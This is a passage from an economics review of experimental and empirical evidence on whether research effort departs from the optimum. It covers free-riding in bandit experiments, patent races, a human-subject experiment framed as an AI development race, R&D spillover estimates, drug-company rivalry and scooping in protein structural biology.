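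People with a shared project often left the research to one person, whom Hoelzemann and Klein call a "lonely pioneer". Before a first success, only one person was researching 63% of the time when pairs shared a project, compared with 20% when their projects were separate. People with a shared project also switched between the options about four times as often. This behavior looks more like the turn-taking of Markov perfect equilibria than like the best equilibrium. Eye-tracking showed that people looked at their partners' results much more when those results were informative.

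### Free-riding or a mistake?

In *Be My Guinea Pig*, Boyce, Bruner and McKee (2009) designed an experiment to separate free-riding from a failure to see that information is valuable. They had 52 students play 20 rounds in changing pairs. Each round had two periods, in each of which a player chose between a sure amount of money and three draws from an urn with an unknown mixture of red and blue balls. A red ball paid $5, so if every mixture is equally likely, three draws are worth $7.50 on average. Both players saw the results of any first-period draws before the second period.

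The sure amount was $4, $8 or $12, and a player with $8 always had a partner with one of the other amounts. Drawing in the first period costs the $8 player an average of 50 cents, but the results help with the second choice. The $8 player should take the sure amount and watch if the partner has $4, since that partner will draw anyway, but should draw if the partner has $12, since that partner won't.

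These equilibrium choices also maximise the pair's joint expected payoff, because one set of draws is enough and the player with the lower sure amount gives up less to make them. The theory therefore predicts free-riding but no gap between equilibrium and cooperative effort, so any gap in the results comes from players departing from equilibrium.

In the first period, players with $4 drew 95% of the time and those with $12 drew 2% of the time, close to the predicted 100% and 0%. Players with $8 drew 22% of the time when their partner had $4, compared with a predicted 0%, and 47% of the time when their partner had $12, compared with a predicted 100%.

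A player who saw no value in information would never draw with $8, while one who valued it but ignored the partner's incentives would draw in both cases. The difference between 22% and 47% therefore shows that some people free-rode strategically, and the fact that even the higher rate was only 47% suggests that many undervalued information. As a result, pairs with $4 and $8 did too much research, and pairs with $8 and $12 did too little.

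Players with $8 lost little by choosing wrongly. Failing to draw cost them 75 cents on average when their partner had $12, and drawing unnecessarily cost them about 36 cents when their partner had $4. Players with $4 or $12 rarely chose wrongly, which would have cost them around $4.

Some of the apparent mistakes may also have been reasonable. A cautious person might prefer a guaranteed $8 to a gamble worth slightly more, even after counting the value of the information. Hoelzemann and Klein add that Boyce and colleagues did not tell players how likely each mixture was, so pessimism or a dislike of unknown odds could explain the same choices.

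### Teams that share the prize

In a team, people can free-ride on the reward as well as the information. In *How teams overcome free-riding in strategic experimentation*, Brütt (2025) studied this with 384 students, who played 30 rounds online in changing pairs. Each round had up to two stages of research on projects with a 50% chance of being sound. Working at a fraction *e* of full effort cost 2*e*² euros per stage. A success paid €13 to both partners and ended the round.

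Half of the pairs worked on a joint project. If it was sound, its chance of success in each stage equalled the pair's average effort. In the other pairs, each person worked on a separate project whose chance of success was half that person's effort, and a success in either project was enough. Brütt also varied whether partners could see each other's first-stage effort.

In a joint project, free-riding should be worse when partners can see each other's effort. If someone works hard and the project fails, the partner becomes more pessimistic and does less in the second stage. People should therefore hold back at first to keep their partner hopeful, which lowers equilibrium effort in the first stage from 34% to 10%.

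The table gives first-stage effort, followed by second-stage effort if the first stage fails.

| Project and visibility | Equilibrium | Observed | Cooperative optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint, effort hidden | 34%, then 65% | 61%, then 34% | 25%, then 100% |
| Joint, effort visible | 10%, then 77% | 71%, then 27% | 25%, then 100% |
| Separate, effort hidden | 47%, then 61% | 50%, then 39% | 74%, then 100% |
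| Separate, effort visible | 50%, then 61% | 57%, then 39% | 74%, then 100% |

In joint projects, starting at 25% effort and moving to full effort after a failure is worth about €4.63 to each partner. This is more than the €4.50 from the plan Brütt gives as the optimum, which is 100% effort in the first stage and none in the second. Both plans are certain to succeed if the project is sound, but the slower start costs little, and an early success saves the cost of the second stage.

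Brütt concludes that teams largely overcame free-riding, because first-stage effort in joint projects was far above equilibrium. However, second-stage effort was far below it. At the average efforts in the table, a sound joint project would succeed by the end of the round 79% of the time with visible effort, the same as in equilibrium, and 74% of the time with hidden effort, compared with 77% in equilibrium. The teams did more of their research early but were no more likely to make the discovery, and their expected payoff was about the same as in equilibrium, at roughly €4 each.

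Making effort visible raised first-stage effort from 61% to 71% in joint projects and from 50% to 57% in separate ones. The increase is statistically significant when Brütt combines the two kinds of project, but only marginally so for joint projects alone. When people worked harder on a joint project with visible effort, they expected their partner to become more pessimistic after a failure and to do less, so they were aware of the risk of discouraging their partner.

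Brütt also finds no sign that people rewarded a partner's hard work in the first stage with extra effort in the second. Her preferred explanation is that people led by example. Those who had seen high effort from earlier partners tended to work harder in later rounds, and effort varied less within groups when it was visible. She didn't measure people's norms directly, so this explanation is tentative.

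First-stage effort was also higher in joint projects than in separate ones. Brütt suggests that joint work strengthens people's sense of belonging to a team, and that they may have been aiming for the group's best outcome. The second suggestion doesn't fit the corrected optimum, which requires less first-stage effort in joint projects. Another possible explanation is that people ignored the second stage. They would then choose 81% effort in a joint project and 68% in separate ones, which matches the observed order, but both figures are higher than the observed ones.

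### Races for a prize

Economists have also tested winner-take-all races. An early experiment, *Appropriability and Market Structure in a Stochastic Invention Model* (Isaac and Reynolds, 1988), found support for equilibrium predictions about how research spending depends on market structure and on how much of an invention's value the inventor can keep.

Later experiments gave the theory less support. *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity* (Kassab and Xie, 2025) reviews several of them. Zizzo (2002) tested Harris and Vickers' model of a race with random progress and found that leaders did not invest more than followers, although the model predicts that they would. Silipo (2005) let competitors cooperate and found that those who started level were more likely to do so, but stopped as they approached the finish. Breitmoser and colleagues (2010) found that people responded less to changes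 in the race than Markov perfect equilibrium predicts. A model that allowed for mistakes fitted their behaviour better.

Kassab and Xie ran 470 two-person races with 94 people in Montreal. The first player to reach 16 points of knowledge won a prize of 20, and the players split it if they tied. In each round, a player could invest nothing, gain one point of knowledge at a cost of 0.2, or gain two at a cost of 0.8. If both invested, each gained an extra point from the other's research. Players started even or with one of them two or four points ahead, and the race could be long or short.

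The equilibrium follows the pattern in Fudenberg and colleagues' example. Tied players both choose high effort, but a player who is at least two points behind quits, and the leader drops to low effort. The cooperative optimum never requires high effort, because the first point in a round costs much less than the second.

Players who were tied chose an average effort of 1.65 in long races and 1.76 in short ones, on a scale from 0 to 2. Both averages are below the equilibrium prediction of 2 but well above the cooperative optimum, which is at most 1. Followers exceeded both the equilibrium and the optimal effort. Those two points behind chose high effort 61% of the time and quit only 21% of the time. Leaders two points ahead chose high effort 73% of the time, probably to protect their lead.

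The table shows how much of the best possible joint payoff the players lost, compared with the loss in equilibrium.

| Starting position | Long race: equilibrium | Long race: observed | Short race: equilibrium | Short race: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level | 38% | 27% | 17% | 14% |
| One player two points ahead | 0% | 20% | 0% | 10% |
| One player four points ahead | 0% | 14% | 0% | 6% |

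Equilibrium analysis predicts more waste than occurs in equal races and none of the waste that occurs in unequal ones. Followers may therefore give up more slowly than Fudenberg and colleagues predicted in arguing that even a small lead can end a race at once. In Kassab and Xie's experiment, followers who stayed in rarely benefited, since players who started ahead won about 95% of the time.

Kassab and Xie also find that players invested more after a round in which they had gained knowledge from their rival, and they attribute this to the spillover. But a spillover occurred exactly when both players had invested in the previous round, so the players may instead have been continuing to invest, or responding to a rival who was still trying. The experiment can't separate these explanations because it included no races without spillovers.

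### An experiment framed as an AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) asked whether competition leads people to take risks. Their analysis covers 338 people who played online in pairs, each acting as a company developing a technology. In each round, a player chose Safe development, which advanced them one step, or Unsafe development, which advanced them 1.5 steps and earned them 1.4 more points. A race lasted nine rounds on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and players who tied split the prize.

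A player who won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything they had earned. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the treatment.

Two players who always choose Safe can expect 59 points each. If both always choose Unsafe, each can expect about 61 points when the maximum is 10%, 27 when it is 60%, and 7 when it is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han calculate that, in the equilibrium among four simple strategies, players always choose Unsafe when the maximum is 10% or 60% and always choose Safe when it is 90%. In the 60% treatment, the equilibrium therefore gives each player fewer points than if both always chose Safe.

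In the experiment, people often chose Unsafe in every treatment, and how often they did so did not differ significantly between maximum risks of 60% and 90%. At 90%, they took more risk than either equilibrium or their joint interest would justify. Fernández Domingos and Han predicted before the experiment that a higher maximum risk would make people more careful and that their general attitudes to risk would help predict their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

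The result in the title comes from a later, exploratory analysis. Among people who had just chosen Safe and whose rival had done the same, those further behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. This effect was barely statistically significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among people who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimates are in the opposite direction, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. A rival's previous choice was a more reliable predictor than position in the race. When the race was level, people who had just chosen Safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to Unsafe if their rival had just chosen Unsafe.

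The experiment is only indirectly about research effort. Players chose how to develop the technology, not how much research to do, and the faster method paid more rather than costing more. Every player had a rival, so the results can't show how much risk people would have taken without one. A setback affected only the player who suffered it, unlike the shared catastrophe in Gan's model.

### What the laboratory leaves out

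The money at stake in these experiments was small, and the cost of free-riding was often much smaller. In Hoelzemann and Klein's experiment, each member of a pair playing a Markov perfect equilibrium would expect to earn only about 25 Australian cents less than at the cooperative optimum. Boyce and colleagues' results suggest that people choose more carefully when mistakes cost more. Firms with millions at stake might therefore behave more as the theory predicts, but that would not necessarily bring them closer to the optimum, and in Kassab and Xie's level races it would increase the waste.

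The races were also short, and players could repeat them. Choices were closer to equilibrium in the second half of Kassab and Xie's sessions, which suggests that players were learning from earlier races. A company developing a new kind of drug may get only one attempt and wait years for the result. The experiments used the chance that a game would end in place of discounting, but players did not have to pay salaries during years of failure or explain the delay to investors.

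Hoelzemann and Klein, like Brütt, told participants the probability that a project was sound and how effort affected the chance of success. Real researchers have to estimate both, and they may disagree. If the most optimistic researchers are the ones who start a project, they may do more research than these experiments suggest, even when they can learn from others. Disagreement also makes the optimum harder to define, because the optimum depends on whose estimate is right.

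Effort in these experiments meant giving up money or clicking on an option. It required no skill or original ideas, and participants had no reputation or career to gain from a discovery. They couldn't talk to each other or sign contracts. The experiments therefore test how people respond to the incentives in the models, but they can't show how large the effort gap is in a real industry.

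## Evidence from firms and scientists

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows the optimal research effort, since it depends partly on discoveries that nobody has made. Economists look for signs that actual effort differs from the optimum. Some compare a firm's return on an extra dollar of research with the return to society as a whole. Others study how drug companies and biologists behave when rivals pursue the same discovery.

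### Private and social returns

The private return to research and development (R&D) is a firm's yearly gain from spending one more dollar on it. The social return is the yearly gain to everyone, including that firm. A profit-seeking firm keeps spending until the private return on its last dollar just covers the cost of the money. Society would benefit from more research if the social return on that dollar is higher than the private return, and from less research if it is lower.

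Comparing private and social returns shows whether firms spend too much or too little on research, but not by how much, which depends on how quickly returns fall as spending rises. Suppose the last dollar of research earns 14% a year for the firm, equal to its cost of capital, and 58% for society. If doubling all research halved the social return, the social optimum would be about four times current spending. If doubling it cut the social return to a quarter, the optimum would be only about twice current spending. Estimated returns apply to current spending, so they don't show which case is more realistic.

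The returns to R&D are also uncertain. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026), a review of the evidence, finds little consensus on how large the benefits are or how to measure the part that spills over to others.

### Separating shared knowledge from stolen business

A firm's research can help other firms, which learn from it, but it can also hurt them by taking their customers. Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, separated the two effects using the fact that firms with similar technology don't always sell similar products. A firm's research should benefit firms that use the same technology in different markets and harm those that sell the same product but use different technologies.

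Technological closeness measures how similarly two firms' patents are spread across patent classes. If half of one firm's patents are for batteries and half are for screens, while all of another's are for batteries, their closeness is about 0.71 on a scale from 0 to 1. Product market closeness compares the firms' sales across industries in the same way. Each firm has two pools of outside research, one for each kind of closeness. Each pool is the sum of other firms' accumulated R&D, weighted by their closeness to the firm. If the battery firm has accumulated $100 million of R&D, it adds about $71 million to the first firm's technology pool.

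The 2013 study used data on 705 listed American firms up to 2001. Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, extended the data to 1,985 firms and, except for patents, to 2015. The table shows their main estimates of what happens to a firm when one of its pools grows by 10%.

| Pool that grows by 10% | Market value relative to fixed capital | Productivity | R&D relative to sales |
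|---|---|---|---|
| Research by technologically close firms | +3.1% | +2.3% | +1.2% |
| Research by product-market rivals | −0.8% | No clear effect | +0.5% |

(Lucking and colleagues' text gives 12.5% and 5.4% for the last column, but their coefficients imply figures about a tenth as large.)

Knowledge from other firms makes a firm more productive and more valuable. Rivals' research makes it less valuable but not less productive, as one would expect from business stealing. Firms also do slightly more R&D when their rivals do more, as in Lee and Wilde's model of a patent race.

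The main threat to these estimates is that something else could affect all the firms in a field at once. A surge in demand for batteries, for example, could raise every battery maker's research and market value, even if none learned from the others. Lucking and colleagues therefore also use differences in R&D tax credits between American states. When a state raises its credit, research becomes cheaper for firms with laboratories there, and the other firms close to them gain or lose for reasons unrelated to demand. With this method, the estimated effect of the technology pool on market value drops by two-thirds, while its estimated effect on productivity rises slightly. The method could still mislead if states changed their tax credits at the same time as other policies that affected these firms.

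### From spillovers to returns

Lucking and colleagues convert the estimates into returns by multiplying them by sales per dollar of accumulated R&D, which is 2.345 for the median firm. A 1% increase in a firm's own R&D stock raises its output by 0.015%, and a 1% increase in its technology pool raises it by 0.231% (from a version of the estimate that leaves out rivals' research). The social return is

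2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%.

The private return leaves out the benefit to other firms but includes business taken from rivals. A 1% increase in rivals' research lowers a firm's market value by 0.086%. Lucking and colleagues assume that half of this loss is output that moves to the innovator and that the rest reflects lower prices. The private return is then

2.345 × (0.015 + 0.5 × 0.086) = 13.6%.

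Business stealing accounts for about three-quarters of this private return. Without it, the firm would earn only about 3.5%.

The earlier study by Bloom and colleagues found a similar social return (55.0%) and a higher private return (20.7%). Lucking and colleagues also found that both returns were about the same in 2015 as in 1985, although knowledge spillovers seemed temporarily larger around the dot-com boom.

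These calculations treat all firms as identical in size, R&D and closeness to other firms. They also measure output by its sale price, which excludes any benefit to buyers beyond that price.

The ratio of social to private returns, about four to one, compares returns on the last dollar spent on research. Any ratio above one therefore suggests that firms do too little research for society, provided that they invest until the private return equals the true cost. The ratio is not comparable with the threshold of 5.5 in the winner-take-all patent race, which compares the total value of a breakthrough with the prize.

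### Returns for the whole economy

Bloom and colleagues' method can find spillovers only between firms with related patents, so it would miss most of the value of a mathematical result that becomes useful to many industries decades later. Researchers can follow an invention's effects further with case studies, but they rarely choose failures as cases. The median social return of 56% in Mansfield and colleagues' case studies may therefore be higher than the return on typical research.

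Jones and Summers (2022), in *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*, avoid tracing spillovers by dividing the economy's total gains from innovation by its total spending on it. They imagine that a country stops all innovation for one year and then resumes exactly where it left off. It saves a year's research costs but reaches every later level of productivity a year late. If productivity grows at a rate *g*, research takes a share *x*/*y* of national income and the discount rate is *r*, the benefit per dollar is

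(*g*/*r*) / (*x*/*y*).

In the United States, growth has averaged about 1.8% a year and R&D takes about 2.7% of national income. At a discount rate of 5%, a year's growth is worth 36% of one year's income, or about $13 for each dollar of R&D. Costs and benefits would be equal at a discount rate of 67%.

This total includes the cost of failed and duplicated projects, and business that firms take from one another cancels out. The main weakness is that the baseline credits R&D with all productivity growth. If only half of the growth came from R&D and the benefits took ten years to arrive, the return would fall from $13 to about $4. Jones and Summers consider such adjustments, as well as benefits that national income leaves out, such as better health and gains to other countries. They conclude that the return is high under plausible assumptions.

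However, it is an average return. Ada and Ben's two attempts return an average of 1.25 per unit spent, even though the second costs more than it adds. The average return can therefore be high even when there is too much research at the margin, and Jones and Summers treat the marginal return as a separate question.

### When taking business is more than a transfer

Bloom and colleagues treat business stealing as a transfer, with no net effect on society. Okumura (2026), in *Allocative Efficiency and the Returns to Innovation*, argues that this is wrong when some firms charge higher markups than others. Suppose a worker paid $100 produces goods worth $130 at one firm and $110 at another. If the second firm innovates, expands and hires the worker away from the first, society loses $20 of output. This loss is separate from any savings from the innovation itself. If the worker moved in the other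 direction, society would gain $20.

Okumura measures these effects for innovations that lower the costs of American public firms. He uses a model of the 2015 economy with data on 3,193 companies and trade between 66 industries. Among innovators with less than 1% of their market, which tend to have lower markups than their rivals, the harm from moving workers and other resources equals 16% of the private return. The average effect across all innovators is close to zero.

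The table gives the ratio of social to private returns. The ranges come from different assumptions about how firms compete and how broadly to define a market. The first row covers all the innovators, and the other two cover the 831 that have both patents and R&D.

| Calculation | Main estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| No knowledge spillovers | 1.14 | 0.99–1.26 |
| Bloom and colleagues' spillovers, Okumura's accounting | 6.24 | 5.39–6.92 |
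| Bloom and colleagues' spillovers and accounting | 2.62 | 2.61–2.65 |

The last two rows differ mainly because Bloom and colleagues count the sales an innovator takes from rivals as part of its private return. At the average markup of 20%, goods that sell for $100 cost about $83 to make, so taking $100 of sales from a rival adds far less than $100 to profit. Counting profit instead of sales lowers the private return and raises the ratio.

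Research also uses workers and equipment that could have produced something else. Okumura estimates that a dollar of R&D costs society $1.20 in lost output. Without knowledge spillovers, the social return would fall short of this cost for 80% of R&D in his main calculation, and for 46% to 90% under other assumptions. Most firms would then be doing more research than is best for society. With spillovers included, the social return exceeds the cost for 99.7% of the R&D done by firms that generate spillovers.

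Whether firms do too much or too little research therefore depends on how much they learn from one another. Okumura takes his figure for this learning from Bloom and colleagues, so his higher ratio is not independent evidence that firms do too little research. His model also covers improvements to existing products, not races in which several firms pursue the same breakthrough.

### Too little for society and too much for the firms

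Firms may do more research than would maximize their joint profit, even when they do too little for society. Suppose a firm's last project costs 10 and earns the firm 10, of which 4 is profit taken from rivals. The firms' joint profit before costs rises by only 6, so they would cancel the project if they merged. If consumers also gain 7 from the project, its total value is 13, which is more than its cost.

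Price cuts can have the same effect. An innovator that lowers its price may force its rivals to lower theirs, and the rivals' customers gain what the rivals lose. Okumura finds that for the median innovation, lost output accounts for 76% of the fall in rivals' profits. The rest comes from price changes, which move money between firms and their customers or suppliers. A merged company would count that money as a loss, although society as a whole does not lose it.

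Lucking and colleagues' estimates allow a rough test of whether American firms do too much research for their own joint profit. If all firms are alike, the sum of the two research pools' effects on market value measures how one firm's research affects all the others together. In the main estimates the sum is 0.324 − 0.086, or about 0.24, so other firms gain overall and firms do too little research even by the cooperative standard. In the estimates that use tax credits, the sum is 0.102 − 0.085, or about 0.02, which is too close to zero to establish the sign.

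There is good evidence that business stealing exists, but not that it outweighs the benefits of shared knowledge for the average firm. It may in some industries. Bloom and colleagues compared drug companies with makers of computer hardware and medical devices, and found that rivalry did the most damage among drug companies, many of which sell similar products.

### Do drug companies race?

In *Racing To Invest?*, Cockburn and Henderson (1994) examined competition between drug companies more directly. They used confidential data from ten companies on individual research programmes over more than 17 years. Five of the companies were American and five European, and together they did about a quarter of the world's drug R&D.

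In a chapter of *Risk and Return* (1999), a volume from Britain's Office of Health Economics, Cockburn compares a research race to the Klondike gold rush. News of gold attracts many prospectors at once, and each nugget one of them finds leaves fewer for the others. If drug research works this way, a company should spend more when its rivals do, and make fewer discoveries when they make more.

The data supported neither prediction. A programme's spending depended almost entirely on what the company had spent on it the year before. Its correlation with rivals' spending was weak, and disappeared once Cockburn and Henderson allowed for scientific advances that made a field more promising. They identified some of these advances from each year's most cited life-science papers. Companies also tended to be more successful when their rivals were. A company whose rivals obtained 10% more important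 patents per research dollar than average obtained about 2% more itself.

Cockburn and Henderson interpret the second result as evidence that companies learn from one another. *Scale, Scope and Spillovers*, a related paper by the same pair, also found that spillovers between firms may greatly increase research productivity. The comparison relies on differences in rivals' results across programmes and years, so its main weakness is that an unmeasured scientific advance could have helped every company in a field at once. The patents also measure drug discovery rather than clinical development, where competition may work differently.

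A weak reaction to rivals' spending doesn't rule out a race. Cockburn notes that a company with a head start may discourage others from trying to catch up, as in Fudenberg and colleagues' model. In Loury's model, each firm does less research when another joins, yet all of them still do too much. So whether firms respond to rivals by doing more or less research doesn't reveal the gap between their effort and the cooperative optimum. Cockburn and Henderson say they cannot tell whether the industry does too much or too little research, because they have no measure of the research's social return. Their results are mainly evidence against the extreme case in which rivals match each other's spending until they have used up the value of the prize.

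The results are also compatible with the strong rivalry that Bloom and colleagues found in the industry, because a rival's discovery can help a company's research and still reduce its profits. After Squibb patented the blood-pressure drug captopril in 1977, other companies developed similar drugs, and there were eventually at least 12 of them. Critics call such drugs wasteful imitations, but Cockburn points out in a chapter for OHE that patients differ in their responses and side effects, so doctors may need several drugs to choose from. Some of the later drugs may have reduced the industry's joint profit and still been worth their cost once the benefits to patients are counted.

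### Learning from a competitor's failed trial

When a company abandons a drug, its competitors have a reason to continue, because they can expect a larger share of the market, and a reason to stop, because they have learned that the approach may not work. Krieger (2021), in *Trials and Terminations*, tested which reason is stronger by comparing how often companies ended projects before and after such news, using projects that the news did not concern as a control group.

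Companies more than doubled the rate at which they ended projects when a competitor had ended one in the same market that used the same technology. What they learned from the competitor's decision therefore influenced them more than the prospect of less competition. The main weakness of this conclusion is that both companies may have been responding to the same outside evidence, such as a new academic study that cast doubt on the approach.

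Krieger's result supports a basic assumption of the bandit models, that researchers become more pessimistic when others fail. It does not show that companies free-ride, because a cooperating group would also abandon projects after bad news. Free-riding would mean delaying one's own trial to see how a competitor's turned out, which the number of terminations doesn't measure. But since companies stop so readily when they hear of a relevant failure, the result suggests that hiding failures is wasteful, as in Akcigit and Liu's model.

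Cambridge Judge Business School's *Drug trials* (2023) summarises a study which found that companies pay close attention to rivals' early investment and testing, although only a successful clinical proof of concept is really informative. A company that imitates rivals at an earlier stage may be entering a crowded field without having learned much.

### Coming second in science

Biologists who study the shapes of proteins deposit their results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, usually before publishing. The archive keeps the results confidential until release. In *Scooped!*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these records to find teams that had independently worked out the same structure before either result was public. They compared the teams that published first with those that lost the race.

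These races were far from winner-take-all. The losers were 2.5% less likely to publish and received about 20% fewer citations, so a winning and a losing paper would split their combined citations roughly 56 to 44. Losing also had only modest effects on scientists' careers.

In the earlier patent-race example, giving the loser more than about 37% of the prize led to too little research. That doesn't show that structural biologists do too little, because the loser in that example stopped work as soon as the rival succeeded, while the losers in Hill and Stein's study received credit only because they had finished the research themselves. Their reward is closer to the split tie in Ada and Ben's race, which encourages a second attempt even when it adds less than it costs. A second structure may still be worthwhile, since it can confirm the first.

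The main difficulty in this comparison is that teams that finish first may also be better, so their papers might have received more citations anyway. The data also leave out teams that gave up before depositing a structure because a rival had already published. Those teams may have lost much more than 20% of the credit, so the study probably understates what scientists risk when they begin a project.

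Fear of losing can also make scientists finish too early. In *Race to the Bottom* (2025), Hill and Stein model researchers who can improve their work by spending longer on it, but risk being overtaken. The most promising projects attract the most competitors, so Hill and Stein expect scientists to rush them the most. To test this, they predicted how important each protein structure would be from what was known before anyone had solved it. The archive of these structures also records technical measures of how well each one fits the experimental data.

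Scientists completed the more promising protein structures faster and at lower quality. Competition could explain the lower quality, but important proteins may also be harder to study. Hill and Stein therefore looked at groups whose members have less to gain from publishing first because their job is to solve many structures for general use. In these groups, the relationship between a project's promise and its quality was weaker, which suggests that competition is at least part of the cause. The comparison is less convincing if these groups chose easier proteins or used different methods.

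This is some of the most direct evidence that competition changes the speed of research, as Whitmeyer's model predicts. But an imperfect early structure can still be useful to other scientists, for example as a starting point for designing a drug. To know whether biologists work too fast for society, one would have to compare the value of those months with the harm from the errors and the work needed to correct them.
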